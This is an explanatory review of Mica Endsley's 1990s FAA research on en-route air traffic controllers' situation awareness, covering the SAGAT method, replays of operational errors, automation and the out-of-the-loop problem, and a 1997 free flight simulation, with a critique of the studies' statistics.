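# Mica Endsley's studies of air traffic controllers' situation awareness and free flight

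## What an en-route controller needs to know

Mica Endsley is a human-factors researcher who studies how people work with complex equipment. Between 1994 and 2000, she and colleagues at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, wrote a series of reports on what controllers must know to keep aircraft apart. The reports also cover what happens to that knowledge when pilots or automation take over some of the decisions. Some of this work responded to free flight, an airline industry proposal to let pilots choose and change their own routes.

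### The job and its rules

American controllers work in three main kinds of facility. Towers handle aircraft on the ground and within about 5 nautical miles of an airport, and terminal facilities handle them from there to about 50 miles out. En-route centers handle most of the flight between these areas, largely above 18,000 ft, according to GAO's *National Airspace System* (1998), a report to Congress by its audit office. There were 20 en-route centers in the 1990s. Each divides its airspace into blocks called sectors, and one controller or a small team works each sector.

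En-route controllers of the period had a radar display, a radio and telephone, and a rack of paper strips, one for each flight. According to *How Controllers Compensate for the Lack of Flight Progress Strips* (Albright, Truitt and colleagues, 1996), the radar display showed position, altitude and speed. Each strip had 31 printed fields, including the planned route and the assigned altitude. Controllers wrote on the strip each time they gave the pilot a new clearance, which is a binding instruction or permission to fly a given route, altitude, heading or speed.

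Controllers give clearances chiefly to preserve separation, the minimum distance between aircraft. Below 29,000 ft, aircraft flying under instrument rules had to be at least 5 miles apart horizontally or 1,000 ft apart vertically. Between 29,000 and 45,000 ft, the vertical minimum was 2,000 ft, though a later program allowed 1,000 ft up to 41,000 ft. Aircraft with enough vertical separation may pass directly over one another.

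A controller who allows less than the minimum separation commits an operational error. Such errors were rare. Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload in a Passive Air Traffic*, count 430 at en-route centers in 1993, against some 37 million aircraft handled, or about one in 86,000. The count is probably fairly complete for aircraft on radar. Rodgers (1993), in *An Examination of the Operational Error Database for Air Route Traffic Control*, explains that from 1984 an automatic alarm went off at the domestic centers whenever two of these aircraft came too close. An operational error is much less serious than a collision, because the minima are set wide enough to leave room for a mistake.

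### Situation awareness

Controllers speak of having "the picture", meaning a running mental model of where every aircraft is and where it is going. Endsley calls this situation awareness (SA) and divides it into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving what is in the environment, such as an aircraft's altitude, its heading or a pilot's request. Level 2 is understanding what those facts mean for the task, for instance that an aircraft has drifted from its assigned route. Level 3 is projecting what will happen next. A controller at level 3 can tell that three aircraft will lose separation in a few minutes and which airspace will be free to move them into.

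Endsley treats SA as separate from decision-making. An experienced controller with a wrong picture of the traffic can make a bad decision, and a trainee may see correctly what is developing but not know what to do about it. The levels also help distinguish novices from experts, since a novice may read the same facts off the screen as an expert but fail to put them together.

To measure SA, Endsley devised the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict and blanks the screens. The participant then answers questions about the traffic, and the experimenter scores the answers against the simulator's records. The participant might have to mark each aircraft's location on an empty map of the sector (level 1) or identify the pairs that will lose separation on their present courses (level 3). SAGAT scores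 a controller's understanding of the traffic instead of relying on the controller's own opinion of it, though researchers have since disputed how valid the score is. The method requires a list of things worth asking about, which the 1994 analysis supplied.

### What free flight would have changed

Under the system of the 1990s, an aircraft followed a specified route with little deviation, and a pilot needed a controller's approval to leave it, for example to avoid a storm. Airlines had complained about this since deregulation in 1978. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) lists three grievances: fixed airways that seldom ran straight between two cities, slow procedures for changing a route, and separation standards tied to the limited precision of radar. Satellite navigation was expected to ease the last of these. One simulation of cross-country flights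 cited by the Council put the potential savings at 6 percent of fuel, a substantial amount for an industry with thin margins.

The Air Transport Association (the airlines' trade body) and several carriers named the idea free flight. In 1994 the FAA asked RTCA, a nonprofit that advises it on aviation technology, to form a committee to define it. The committee's definition, reproduced in FAA's *Advancing Free Flight Through Human Factors* (1995), describes a way of flying under instrument rules that lets aircraft operators choose their own route and speed during the flight. Controllers would restrict that freedom only to ensure separation, to avoid overloading an airport, to keep aircraft out of special-use airspace such as military ranges, or for safety generally. Each restriction was to be no wider and no longer than the problem required. RTCA's *Task Force 3 Final Report on Free Flight Implementation*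 (1995), published that October, set out a plan for phasing in free flight.

The plan surrounded each aircraft with two imaginary zones. The inner one, called the protected zone, was never to touch another aircraft's protected zone. Pilots could maneuver as they liked until their larger alert zones met, at which point someone might have to step in.

Who that someone would be was unsettled. The journalist Ramon Lopez, reporting on the task force's plan for *Flight International*, wrote that the flight plan would stop being the basis for separation and that responsibility for ensuring separation would sometimes shift to the cockpit. An FAA workshop of about 70 specialists in June 1995 had treated that shift as an open question. By 1998 GAO could state that controllers would keep the ultimate authority. The National Research Council found that people used "free flight" for quite different arrangements.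 In the most radical, controllers would watch passively and take control only when danger appeared. In a middle version, pilots would announce a maneuver and carry it out unless a controller vetoed it. In the most cautious, pilots would still ask and controllers approve, as under the existing rule, but there would be many more requests and approvals. Self-separation, in which pilots are responsible for keeping clear of other aircraft, belongs at the radical end.

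### The 1994 analysis

Before anyone could say what such a change would do to a controller's picture, someone had to write down what the picture contained. Endsley and Rodgers (1994), in *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control*, did this with a method called goal-directed task analysis. The analyst starts from what the controller is trying to achieve and works down to the facts needed. One branch of their analysis runs as follows:

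- **Goal:** avoid conflicts.
- **Subgoal:** check that an aircraft is conforming to its clearance.
- **Decision:** is it moving to its assigned altitude fast enough?
- **Information needed:** the time until it gets there and the size of any deviation, which in turn require its current altitude, its assigned altitude and its rate of climb or descent.

The method deliberately leaves out equipment, so the analysis is the same whether the controller reads the assigned altitude from a strip, hears it on the radio or remembers it. This makes the list usable for judging systems that do not exist yet, including free flight.

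Endsley and Rodgers drew on three sources. They began with an existing FAA taxonomy of controller tasks and turned it into diagrams. They then individually interviewed eight controllers working as instructors at the FAA Academy in Oklahoma City. Each instructor first watched a re-creation of one or two real incidents to prompt recall, then spent 90 minutes going through one or more major tasks. In a second 90-minute session, the instructor corrected the resulting breakdown and answered questions that the other interviews had raised. The third source was a set of seven videotaped simulations that another team had made for an earlier study, each about half an hour long, with interviews in which the controllers explained their thinking. Endsley and Rodgers used the tapes to catch what the instructors had left out, because experts tend to summarize and over-generalize when they describe their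 own work. Finally, all eight instructors reviewed the complete draft.

The analysis divides the overall goal of safe flight into three main goals. The first is to avoid conflicts with other aircraft, restricted airspace and the ground. The second is to provide flight service, which includes clearances, arrivals, departures and handing a sector over to the next controller. The third is to handle perturbations: bad weather, emergencies, failed equipment, special operations such as air shows, and possible controller overload.

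Endsley and Rodgers used the full breakdown to compile a table of requirements at each level of SA. Level 1 is the longest part and includes obvious items such as identity, position, altitude and groundspeed, as well as the fuel on board, the active runways and whether a pilot has repeated a clearance back correctly. Level 2 covers the current separation and how it compares with the limit, how far an aircraft has deviated from its assigned altitude or route, how weather affects the sector's workload, and how far the controller can trust a displayed altitude or position. Level 3 covers projected routes and separation, the movement of storms, and the likely effects of a new clearance on fuel, traffic flow and other controllers' workload. The division between levels is not entirely consistent, since "projected time in airspace" is in level 2 although projection is by definition level 3.

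Pilot intentions appear at level 1 as a fact the controller needs to perceive, and at level 3 as part of what the controller uses to project the aircraft's route.

### Assessing the separation of two aircraft

The subgoal "assess aircraft separation" shows why intent matters. Endsley and Rodgers break it into questions about vertical separation, lateral separation and separation from uncontrolled objects. To assess vertical separation, the controller needs to know the present and projected gap between the aircraft, and therefore each one's current altitude, assigned altitude and rate of climb or descent, as well as the accuracy of the altitude reading. To assess lateral separation, the controller needs to know whether the paths will cross, whether one aircraft will overtake the other, and how soon they will converge.

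In a hypothetical example, aircraft A is level at 33,000 ft, and aircraft B is passing 29,000 ft and climbing at 1,500 ft a minute. In three minutes, both will reach the point where their paths cross. If B keeps climbing, it will be at 33,500 ft by then, only 500 ft above A. If the controller has cleared B only to 31,000 ft, it will level off there and pass 2,000 ft below A, which is legal. The table assumes that both aircraft fly at 480 nautical miles an hour on paths that cross at right angles.

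| Time from now | Horizontal distance | B keeps climbing: altitude (gap to A) | B stops at 31,000 ft: altitude (gap to A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 34 miles | 29,000 ft (4,000 ft) | 29,000 ft (4,000 ft) |
| 80 seconds | 19 miles | 31,000 ft (2,000 ft) | 31,000 ft (2,000 ft) |
| 160 seconds | 4 miles | 33,000 ft (0 ft) | 31,000 ft (2,000 ft) |
| 180 seconds | 0 miles | 33,500 ft (500 ft) | 31,000 ft (2,000 ft) |

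For the first 80 seconds, B's radar track is the same in both cases. A controller who has only the track must either move one of the aircraft, perhaps unnecessarily, or wait to see whether B levels off, by which time 100 seconds remain. A controller who knows B's assigned altitude can tell the cases apart at once. The conflict alert in the centers' computers flashed the labels of two aircraft when it projected a loss of separation within three minutes. But Albright and colleagues note that it also flashed for pairs that would never have lost separation, so a controller could not have told the two cases apart from an alert alone.

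The assigned altitude is a good guide only if the pilot has the same number in mind. If the controller says 31,000 ft but B's pilot hears 33,000, B will level off at A's altitude just before the paths cross. The requirements under "issue clearance" therefore include a correct and complete readback from the right aircraft. In an earlier study that Endsley and Rodgers cite, Mark Rodgers and Lendell Nye found readback problems in 20 percent of the operational errors they examined. Mistakes about altitude were more likely to be involved in the severe errors.

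The example also suggests what free flight would take away. Under "projected aircraft route" the analysis lists 14 pieces of information, including four assigned values: heading, route, altitude and airspeed. In the existing system these substitute for knowing the pilot's intent, and the controller knows them because a controller issued them. The analysis lists "pilot intentions" without breaking it down further. Where pilots choose their own altitude and heading, the assigned values disappear or become out of date, and the controller has to rely on knowing the pilot's intentions instead. This would affect much more than separation, because the analysis also refers to the projected route for avoiding restricted airspace, staying clear of terrain, sequencing arrivals and dealing with emergencies. The National Research Council made a similar point about cockpit traffic displays. It argued that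 an aircraft's present speed and direction predict a good deal, but that knowing whether the pilot intends to level off or slow down predicts considerably more.

### How far the list can be trusted

Most of the breakdown came from interviews with only eight people, all of them instructors. They had worked as fully qualified controllers for an average of 6.2 years, but had been away from live traffic for an average of 11 months, and two had been away for at least 19. Since each interview covered only some of the tasks, parts of the breakdown may have originated with one or two people. The same eight reviewed the final draft, although quality assurance specialists at the Atlanta center also helped check it.

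Endsley and Rodgers acknowledge other limits. They did not rank the goals, and they recorded what controllers would ideally like to know, some of which no system of the time could provide. They also did not consider whether anyone could absorb it all. They argue against treating any item as dispensable, because a secondary matter can become urgent while nobody is attending to it. They cite a near-collision between a DC-10 and an L-1011 in which the controller had noticed the possible conflict, became busy with lesser tasks and failed to mention it to the controller taking over. One pilot avoided the collision with a last-minute maneuver that injured 24 people. The case is a fair warning, but designers still have to decide what to leave off a crowded screen, and an unranked list gives them little help.

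The largest gap is that nobody tested whether each item affects performance. Endsley and Rodgers cite a study in which people with better SA did better in a control simulator, but that correlation doesn't show whether fuel, winds or pilot intentions matter individually. To find out, an experimenter has to add or remove information and watch what controllers do. Albright and colleagues came close to this in 1996, when they had 20 Atlanta controllers work simulated traffic once with flight strips and once without. Neither performance nor reported workload differed, but without strips the controllers called up more flight plans on a secondary screen and took longer to grant pilots' requests. They evidently still wanted the information and could still get it, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have managed without it.

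## What controllers miss when they only watch traffic

The 1994 list gave researchers questions to ask about any traffic situation. Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, put these questions to controllers who were watching recordings of real operational errors. Such errors are hard to produce in a simulator, so the recordings let researchers study what controllers attend to just before one happens. Watching a recording is also a form of passive monitoring, which means watching traffic that someone or something else controls. Passive monitoring would be most of a controller's job under the most radical version of free flight or with a highly automated system.

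### Replays of 14 operational errors

The recordings came from SATORI, an FAA system that re-creates a controller's radar picture from a center's computer tapes and plays it in sync with the recorded conversations. Twenty fully qualified controllers at the Atlanta center took time away from their shifts to take part. Each watched three errors from 1993 or 1994, all in a part of the center's airspace they were certified to work. Four controllers saw each error. One of the 15 recordings had faulty data, which left 14 errors and 56 viewings.

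Each recording covered the ten minutes before an error. Using a version of SAGAT, the experimenters stopped it two minutes before the error and again when the error occurred. Nobody told the controllers that an error was coming, though they may have guessed by the third recording. At each stop, the controllers marked on a map the aircraft they knew of, answered questions about each one, and named any pair that had lost separation or would lose it if both aircraft kept to their assigned courses.

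Each stop had an average of 12.9 aircraft, and the controllers marked 67.1 percent of them. Their marks were off by an average of 9.6 miles, almost twice the minimum horizontal separation, although some of that error may come from aircraft moving while the controller was looking elsewhere. The table shows how often they were right about the aircraft they marked.

| Question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
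| Climbing, descending or level | 66.4% |
| Altitude, within 300 ft | 59.7% |
| Heading, within 15 degrees | 48.4% |
| Number in the call sign | 38.4% |
| Turning or flying straight | 35.1% |
| Groundspeed, within 10 knots | 28.0% |

These percentages leave out the aircraft that the controllers failed to mark. Counting those, the controllers knew the altitude of only about two in five aircraft. The scoring was harsh, though, because Endsley and Rodgers counted a blank as a wrong answer, and a controller might easily write nothing about turning for an aircraft that was flying straight. Some of the unmarked aircraft may also have been outside the controller's responsibility. Investigators' reports on ten of the errors give an average of about eight aircraft in the sector, so the figure of 12.9 aircraft probably includes some that the sector was not handling.

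The controllers did worst on clearances. They identified only 23.2 percent of the aircraft that still had a clearance to complete. For the aircraft they identified, they knew 74.4 percent of the time whether the pilot had received the clearance correctly. An uncompleted clearance was the deciding factor in the earlier example of aircraft A and B. Endsley and Rodgers connect this result with readback errors.

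Controllers also recalled a smaller share of the aircraft as traffic increased. The number of aircraft accounted for a third of the variation in the share they marked, and as it rose they also became less accurate about altitude, speed, heading and call signs. Endsley and Rodgers write that recall declined quickly beyond about eight to ten aircraft. Their statistical tests fitted straight lines, which can't locate a threshold, so they seem to have based that figure on looking at the plotted data. The controllers also filled in the NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire, estimating how hard they would have been working if they had been controlling the traffic. These ratings accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in the share of aircraft marked.

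Controllers' accuracy about separation did not fall as traffic rose. Endsley and Rodgers take this to mean that busy controllers drop other details to keep track of possible conflicts. They think this strategy is sensible and usually works, but will occasionally allow an error.

### Did the controllers see the errors coming?

Endsley and Rodgers report that the controllers named 86.2 percent of the aircraft pairs that had lost separation or would lose it within two minutes. The researchers did not count false alarms, so a controller who named every doubtful pair would have scored well.

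The 86.2 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with their own breakdown of the results by error. Two minutes before the error, viewers named the pair involved in only 6 of 56 viewings, spread across four of the 14 scenarios. At the moment of the error, they named the pair in 47 of 56, or 84 percent. The two stops together give 53 of 112, or 47 percent, so 86.2 percent cannot be their average. It does not seem to come from the second stop alone either, because the test relating this question to traffic used all 112 stops.

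A possible explanation is that Endsley and Rodgers scored many of the first stops as correct because no pair was yet on a conflicting course. In several of the errors, a controller cleared one aircraft to climb or descend into the path of another. If the clearance came in the last two minutes, no viewer could have named the pair at the first stop. This would also explain why overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the stops, which would be surprising if the score for naming pairs had jumped from 11 to 84 percent. But Endsley and Rodgers do not describe how they scored the first stop or say when the controllers issued the clearances, so the discrepancy remains unexplained. The 86.2 percent is therefore poor evidence that the viewers could see conflicts developing, and the 6 in 56 is not clear evidence that they couldn't, since some conflicts may not yet have existed.

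The second stop is easier to interpret. In eight of the 14 scenarios, at least one viewer failed to name the pair that had lost separation. In five of those eight, viewers had also failed to mark at least one of the two aircraft, which suggests they had been attending to another part of the screen.

### From replays to automation

Endsley and Rodgers argue that situation awareness (SA) may suffer when controllers only watch traffic, and that designers of automation should take this risk seriously. Their experiment had no group of controllers working the same traffic, so they compared their results with an earlier simulation by Richard Mogford and Brian Tansley, in which trainees controlled the aircraft themselves. The trainees' accuracy was 86 percent for position, 82 percent for heading, 73 percent for altitude, 55 percent for call signs and 53 percent for speed. Endsley and Rodgers consider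 the comparison important because trainees should have had worse SA than experienced controllers.

The comparison is weak because Endsley and Rodgers do not report how many aircraft were in the trainees' simulation or how close an answer had to be to count as correct. They found that traffic makes a large difference to recall, and they had chosen unusually busy recordings, with an average of 8.4 aircraft in those from Atlanta. Fewer aircraft or more lenient scoring in the trainees' simulation could explain much of the gap.

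The viewers did better, however, when compared with the controllers who had made the errors. Investigators recorded whether 12 of those controllers had known that an error was happening, and eight had not. The viewers missed the pair at that moment in only 9 of 56 viewings. The comparison is unfair because Endsley and Rodgers chose recordings in which the original controller had failed, and they prompted the viewers with a direct question. Still, it shows that controllers can miss errors while actively controlling traffic, and that these situations were difficult for anyone.

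Endsley and Rodgers acknowledge most of this. They write that absolute levels of SA might differ for controllers in charge of the traffic, but that the pattern of attention is probably valid. They recommend collecting comparable data in simulations of active control.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

The concern about automation came from a laboratory experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995), *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, in which people did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to work out what to do. When the program failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions on their own. This is an example of the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who monitor automation tend to notice failures late and take over poorly. The amount of control people kept made a major difference. With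 less automation, they stayed involved in the decisions, had better situation awareness and were more able to do the task by hand.

Endsley and Kiris consider several causes. People may lose skills they no longer practice, or pay less attention because they trust the system. The automation may remove feedback they used to get from doing the task. They may also process information passively, receiving an answer instead of working it out, which Endsley and Kiris concluded was the most likely reason for the loss of SA in their experiment. If they are right, telling controllers to watch more carefully would not solve the problem, because they could look at every aircraft and still not understand how the aircraft relate to one another.

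In a February 2000 talk, *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Endsley used the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, as an example. The crew meant to fly to a beacon called Rozo and entered "R", its identifier on their chart, into the flight computer. In the computer's database, "R" stood for a beacon near Bogotá, so the aircraft turned off course. The pilots took more than a minute to notice, then spent several more minutes working out what the automation was doing. They turned back toward the right course but kept descending, apparently unaware of how close they were to the terrain.

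The effect of automation depends on which part of a task the machine takes over. In *Level of Automation Effects on Performance, Situation Awareness and Workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) tested a range of levels between manual control and full automation on a simulated control task. According to Endsley, people did better in normal operation when the machine carried out decisions for them, and worse when it helped to generate strategies. After a failure, they recovered most slowly if the automation had let them line up tasks in advance. Situation awareness was better and workload lower at some of the higher levels of automation, so more automation did not always mean less awareness.

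In *Situation Awareness, Automation & Free Flight* (1997), Endsley applied this research to the airlines' proposal. She concluded that some forms of automation can help, while others reduce situation awareness and lead to out-of-the-loop errors. Free flight could increase the use of airspace, but doing so safely would depend on suitable changes to the air traffic control system.

The argument assumes that handing decisions to pilots affects a controller in much the same way as handing them to a machine. The National Research Council agreed, writing that the loss of authority and information may have similar implications for the controller in either case. This is plausible but doesn't follow from the laboratory results. Pilots can answer questions on the radio, for instance, and they fail in different ways from software.

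### Watching compared with controlling

Two years after the replay study, FAA researchers ran a simulation that compared controlling traffic with only watching it, a comparison the earlier study had lacked. In *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, Willems and Truitt (1999) trained controllers from several centers on an invented sector. Each controller then worked four 30-minute scenarios, controlling traffic as usual in some and watching without giving instructions or talking to pilots in others. Traffic was moderate or heavy in each case. Willems and Truitt asked questions while the simulation ran, rather than stopping it, and timed the answers, on the theory that a controller with a good picture of the traffic will answer faster.

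Controllers answered more slowly when they were only watching. Heavy traffic sharply reduced their situation awareness (SA) when they were monitoring, but traffic made no difference to their answers when they were in control. Workload is unlikely to explain the drop, because monitors had less to do and reported lower workload. They also recalled fewer aircraft positions correctly at the end. Yet the controllers believed their SA was equally good in both roles, which is worrying because a monitor has to know when to step in.

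Some measures showed no loss. The number and length of the controllers' glances did not change, and they looked at things in a more structured order when monitoring than when in control. Monitoring also did not change how they organized aircraft positions in memory. Willems and Truitt suggest that half an hour may be too short to alter well-practiced habits of looking. Half-hour sessions also can't show what happens to someone who has monitored traffic for months.

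Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman (2001) looked more directly at whether monitors detect conflicts. In their simulation, controllers either found and resolved conflicts themselves or only clicked a button when they saw one. The same traffic served for both roles, with call signs, routes and sector boundaries changed so that the controllers would not recognize it. *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* (2026), a summary of their paper, gives these results:

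| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average warning before a conflict | 251 seconds in control, 197 seconds monitoring |
| Delay from monitoring, about 17 aircraft | 118 seconds |
| Delay from monitoring, about 11 aircraft | None |
| Conflicts missed, about 17 aircraft | 65%, no significant difference between roles |
| Conflicts missed, about 11 aircraft | 15%, no significant difference between roles |
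| Altitudes recalled | 17% in control, 6% monitoring, a marginal difference |

Monitoring made controllers notice conflicts later in heavy traffic, but they did not miss significantly more of them. Workload did not differ significantly between the two roles, unlike in Willems and Truitt's experiment. The delay is still large. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods describe the controller's proposed role as management by exception, in which aircraft have more freedom over their flight paths and the controller handles the exceptions. Noticing an exception two minutes later leaves the controller less time to deal with it. The size of the effect is uncertain, however, because the controllers missed about two-thirds of the conflicts in heavy traffic. If Metzger and Parasuraman timed only the conflicts that controllers detected, the 118-second figure comes from only about a third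 of the conflicts.

In both experiments, someone else made the controller's decisions. An intermediate arrangement leaves the decisions with the controller and adds software that predicts conflicts. Willems and Heiney tested this with 16 controllers, using SAGAT among other measures (*Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, 2002). Endsley contributed to the introduction and supplied SAGAT, so the study was not wholly independent of her work. The controllers had paper strips, electronic strips with conflict warnings, or a fuller system that also let them try out a solution before issuing it. Each took turns as the radar controller and as the data controller, who helps with planning and coordination.

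SA was generally lower and workload higher with more automation. On some measures, however, SA was lower with the limited system than with either the full system or none. Lower SA did not necessarily mean worse control. Where the observers, experienced controllers who watched the participants work, saw a difference in performance, they tended to rate it higher with more automation.

Willems and Heiney also offer an explanation other than passive processing. The software drew the data controller's eyes away from the radar display, and in heavy traffic the radar controller needed the data controller's help with immediate problems. The participants were new to the software, and they trusted it least in heavy traffic even though its calculations had not changed. Some of the harm might therefore disappear with practice or with a different division of work between the two controllers. This experiment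 gives little support to a general claim that automation damages SA. The two comparisons of watching and controlling support a narrower claim, that controllers who give up decisions about separation become slower to understand heavy traffic and may not realize it.

Endsley's later work covered the same subject outside air traffic control. In the 2000 talk, she recommended training pilots to recognize when they should switch to a lower level of automation. SA Technologies, the company for which she gave the talk, lists among its publications a 2015 report for the US Air Force on people working with autonomous systems and a 2017 study of the Tesla Model S. Her 2017 article *From Here to Autonomy* presents lessons from research on people and automation, and a 2020 chapter discusses the difficulty of maintaining SA in future autonomous vehicles.

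## The 1997 free flight experiment

The controllers in the replay study watched ordinary traffic on its usual routes, but free flight would also change the traffic. Endsley, Mogford and colleagues simulated free flight conditions at the FAA's technical center in New Jersey and reported the results in *Effect of Free Flight Conditions on Controller Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness* (1997). Most earlier work on free flight had been analysis on paper.

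### Four conditions

Ten fully qualified controllers from the Jacksonville center took part for three days each. They worked a high-altitude sector from their own center, which handles flights heading for Miami and climbing out of Orlando. They had a radar display and paper strips but no new tools, because Endsley and colleagues wanted to measure the effect of the procedures alone. Staff at keyboards played the pilots. There were four conditions:

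| Condition | Routes | What a pilot did before deviating |
|---|---|---|
| Normal routes | Airways | Asked the controller and waited for approval |
| Direct routes | Direct | Asked the controller and waited for approval |
| Announced deviations | Direct | Told the controller while starting the maneuver |
| Unannounced deviations | Direct | Nothing, unless the controller asked |

Every scenario had two moving storms, an area of turbulence, and a script of 13 to 18 deviations, mostly to avoid the weather. To write the scripts, experienced controllers worked the traffic beforehand and noted when pilots would normally ask to deviate. In the last two conditions, the controller was to refuse or change a deviation only if safety required it.

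Each condition takes away one more thing than the last. Direct routes remove the structure of the traffic. Hoekstra (2002), in *Free Flight with Airborne Separation Assurance*, explains that airways confine possible conflicts to intersections and to aircraft that are changing altitude or overtaking, which lets one person monitor a whole sector. Announced deviations then remove the controller's prior approval. Finally, unannounced deviations remove the controller's knowledge of the pilot's intent, so a controller who sees an aircraft start to climb does not know where it will level off, as with aircraft B in the earlier example.

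The controllers remained responsible for separation throughout. The simulated pilots followed their scripts and had no display of nearby traffic. Even in the last condition, controllers had to keep aircraft apart while the pilots maneuvered without regard to one another, so the experiment did not test self-separation.

Each controller practiced for an hour in each condition and then worked two test runs in it, for a total of 80 runs. Endsley and colleagues froze each run four times to ask the SAGAT questions. Supervisors from the Jacksonville center served as observers.

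### Errors, workload and performance

The controllers committed 13 operational errors, seven of them in the runs with unannounced deviations. If all four conditions were equally safe, each would have about three on average. Endsley and colleagues used Cochran's Q test to compare how many controllers had an error in each condition. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 8 percent of the time (Q = 6.75, p = .080), which is above the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. They call the result "worthy of concern", which is reasonable for a safety measure, but 13 errors are too few to show whether unannounced deviations increased the risk, or by how much. The observers saw no significant difference in how well the controllers maintained separation.

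The evidence on workload is also mixed. Controllers' NASA-TLX scores after each run were higher in all three free flight conditions than on normal routes, as were observers' workload ratings. But the ratings controllers gave every five minutes during the runs did not differ significantly between conditions. Endsley and colleagues checked whether the post-run scores reflected only the busiest or final minutes of a run, but this did not explain the discrepancy.

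Controllers did not make more or longer radio calls, or more keyboard entries, in any condition. Endsley and colleagues had thought free flight might require controllers to talk more to find out what pilots were doing. If the extra workload was real, it was probably mental, such as the effort of following aircraft that no longer kept to familiar paths. Controllers did issue fewer speed changes on direct routes, where aircraft less often fly one behind another, so a faster one is less likely to catch up with a slower one.

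Observers rated overall performance lower in both conditions where pilots could deviate without approval. The controllers' ratings of their own performance did not change, but this test seems to have used only five of the ten controllers because so many questionnaires were incomplete. The two sets of ratings were almost unrelated (r = .08), and neither was related to the number of separation losses. The observers knew which condition they were watching, so their expectations may have influenced their scores.

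No gain in efficiency offset these drawbacks. Controllers handled about as many flights in each condition, and the aircraft flew about the same distance. These results are weak evidence of what airlines would save, however, because the simulation covered one sector, and Endsley and colleagues had changed the origin or destination of some flights so that their direct routes would still cross it.

### What the controllers knew about the traffic

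The controllers' situation awareness (SA) fell on some SAGAT questions but not on most. The table shows where the main measures were significantly worse than on normal routes:

| Measure | Direct routes | Announced deviations | Unannounced deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX workload | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Observers' rating of performance | – | Worse | Worse |
| Observers' rating of attention and SA | – | – | Worse |
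| SAGAT: location of all aircraft | – | Worse | Worse |
| SAGAT: location of aircraft under the controller's control | Worse | – | – |
| SAGAT: letters in the call sign | Worse | – | Worse |
| SAGAT: next sector the aircraft will enter | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| SAGAT: aircraft affected by weather | Worse | – | Worse |

Controllers knew the altitude, speed and heading of the aircraft they recalled about equally well in every condition. The declines in their knowledge of an aircraft's next sector and the effect of weather are more worrying, because questions about these test the higher levels of SA.

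Three questions concerned clearances: which aircraft had not yet completed one, whether the pilot had received it correctly, and whether the aircraft was complying with it. Controllers tended to do worse on these under free flight, but none of the differences was significant (p = .079, .057 and .057). The executive summary nevertheless lists all three among the significant losses. This overstates the evidence on clearances, an area where the replay study had already found controllers weak.

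The results section doesn't mention the question about which pairs of aircraft were in conflict, the one closest to the controller's main job. Controllers' answers to it presumably showed no significant change. If so, the experiment found that controllers knew less about the traffic in several respects, but not that they became worse at identifying conflicts when asked.

### Predictability or lost authority?

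Endsley and colleagues give two reasons why SA may have suffered. Controllers may have experienced the out-of-the-loop problem because they were watching pilots' decisions instead of making their own. The traffic had also become harder to predict. The researchers put more weight on the loss of predictability, which could account for both the higher workload and the lower SA.

The direct-route condition supports this view. Controllers in that condition approved every deviation, as they did on normal routes, so lost authority cannot explain why their NASA-TLX scores rose and they did worse on four of the SAGAT measures in the table. The National Research Council nevertheless described the experiment as showing that SA fell as pilots gained authority, although its possible reasons included the loss of orderly routes as well as controllers' poorer memory for changes they have only watched.

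Lost authority also doesn't explain the scores for call signs and weather well. These scores were significantly below the baseline with direct routes and with unannounced deviations, but not with announced deviations, even though controllers had already lost the right of prior approval in that condition. Controllers knew from the announcements which aircraft was about to move, which may have helped. But pilots' requests in the direct-route condition contained much the same information, so predictability doesn't fully explain the pattern either. Some of the pattern may be noise. A score that is not significantly below the baseline may still be no better than the score in a neighboring condition, and Endsley and colleagues report few comparisons between neighboring conditions.

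Other results may reflect pilots' authority to deviate. The observers' performance ratings and the number of aircraft that controllers located in the whole sector fell significantly only when pilots could deviate without approval. The experiment could not fully separate the effects of authority and direct routes because it had no condition in which pilots could deviate freely from ordinary airways.

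"Predictability" may also partly mean familiarity. The controllers worked at the center whose airways appeared in the baseline, and had an hour to practice each alternative. In *Visual Search in Complex Displays*, Remington, Johnston and colleagues (2000) varied fixed routes and altitude restrictions separately in four experiments on how controllers detect conflicts. Removing the altitude restrictions made detection slightly worse, and removing the fixed routes had almost no ill effect. Direct routes may therefore make a sector more tiring to follow without making conflicts much harder to find.

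### How reliable are the statistics?

Most of the tests report an F statistic, which compares the differences between conditions with the remaining variation in the data. The second of its two degrees-of-freedom values depends on how many observations are treated as independent. With ten controllers who each worked in all four conditions, that value should be 27. It is 27 for the workload ratings made during the runs, but 298 for aircraft location. The 80 runs contained 320 freezes, so Endsley and colleagues seem to have treated each freeze as if it came from a different person. The NASA-TLX test has a similar problem, with a value of 66.

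Answers from the same controller are not independent, and treating them as if they were can make a chance difference look significant. It can also hide a real difference, because stable differences between controllers add to the noise in the test. We cannot tell which error was larger without the original answers. Endsley and colleagues also ran about 20 tests on the SAGAT answers without correcting for the number of tests. They found five significant results, when about one would be expected by chance.

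Some of the printed p values are wrong. The same result, F(3, 21) = 3.65, appears once with p = .004 and once with p = .029, and only the second is correct. For the observers' ratings of performance, F(3, 21) = 5.50 gives a p value of about .006, not the printed .001. These errors do not change which results are significant. Two of the clearance questions have identical F and p values, which may be another copying error.

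Endsley and colleagues describe the experiment as a first look at the problem. They note that controllers may need more than a few hours in each condition to adapt. Some controllers had already begun to ask pilots about their intentions as soon as the aircraft entered the sector. They also suggest that new displays could restore some of the lost predictability.

### Could pilots keep themselves apart?

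Endsley and colleagues concede that the problems they found may not matter if automation or pilots can ensure separation on their own, as supporters of self-separation could argue. But they write that the problems need solutions if controllers remain as a safety net.

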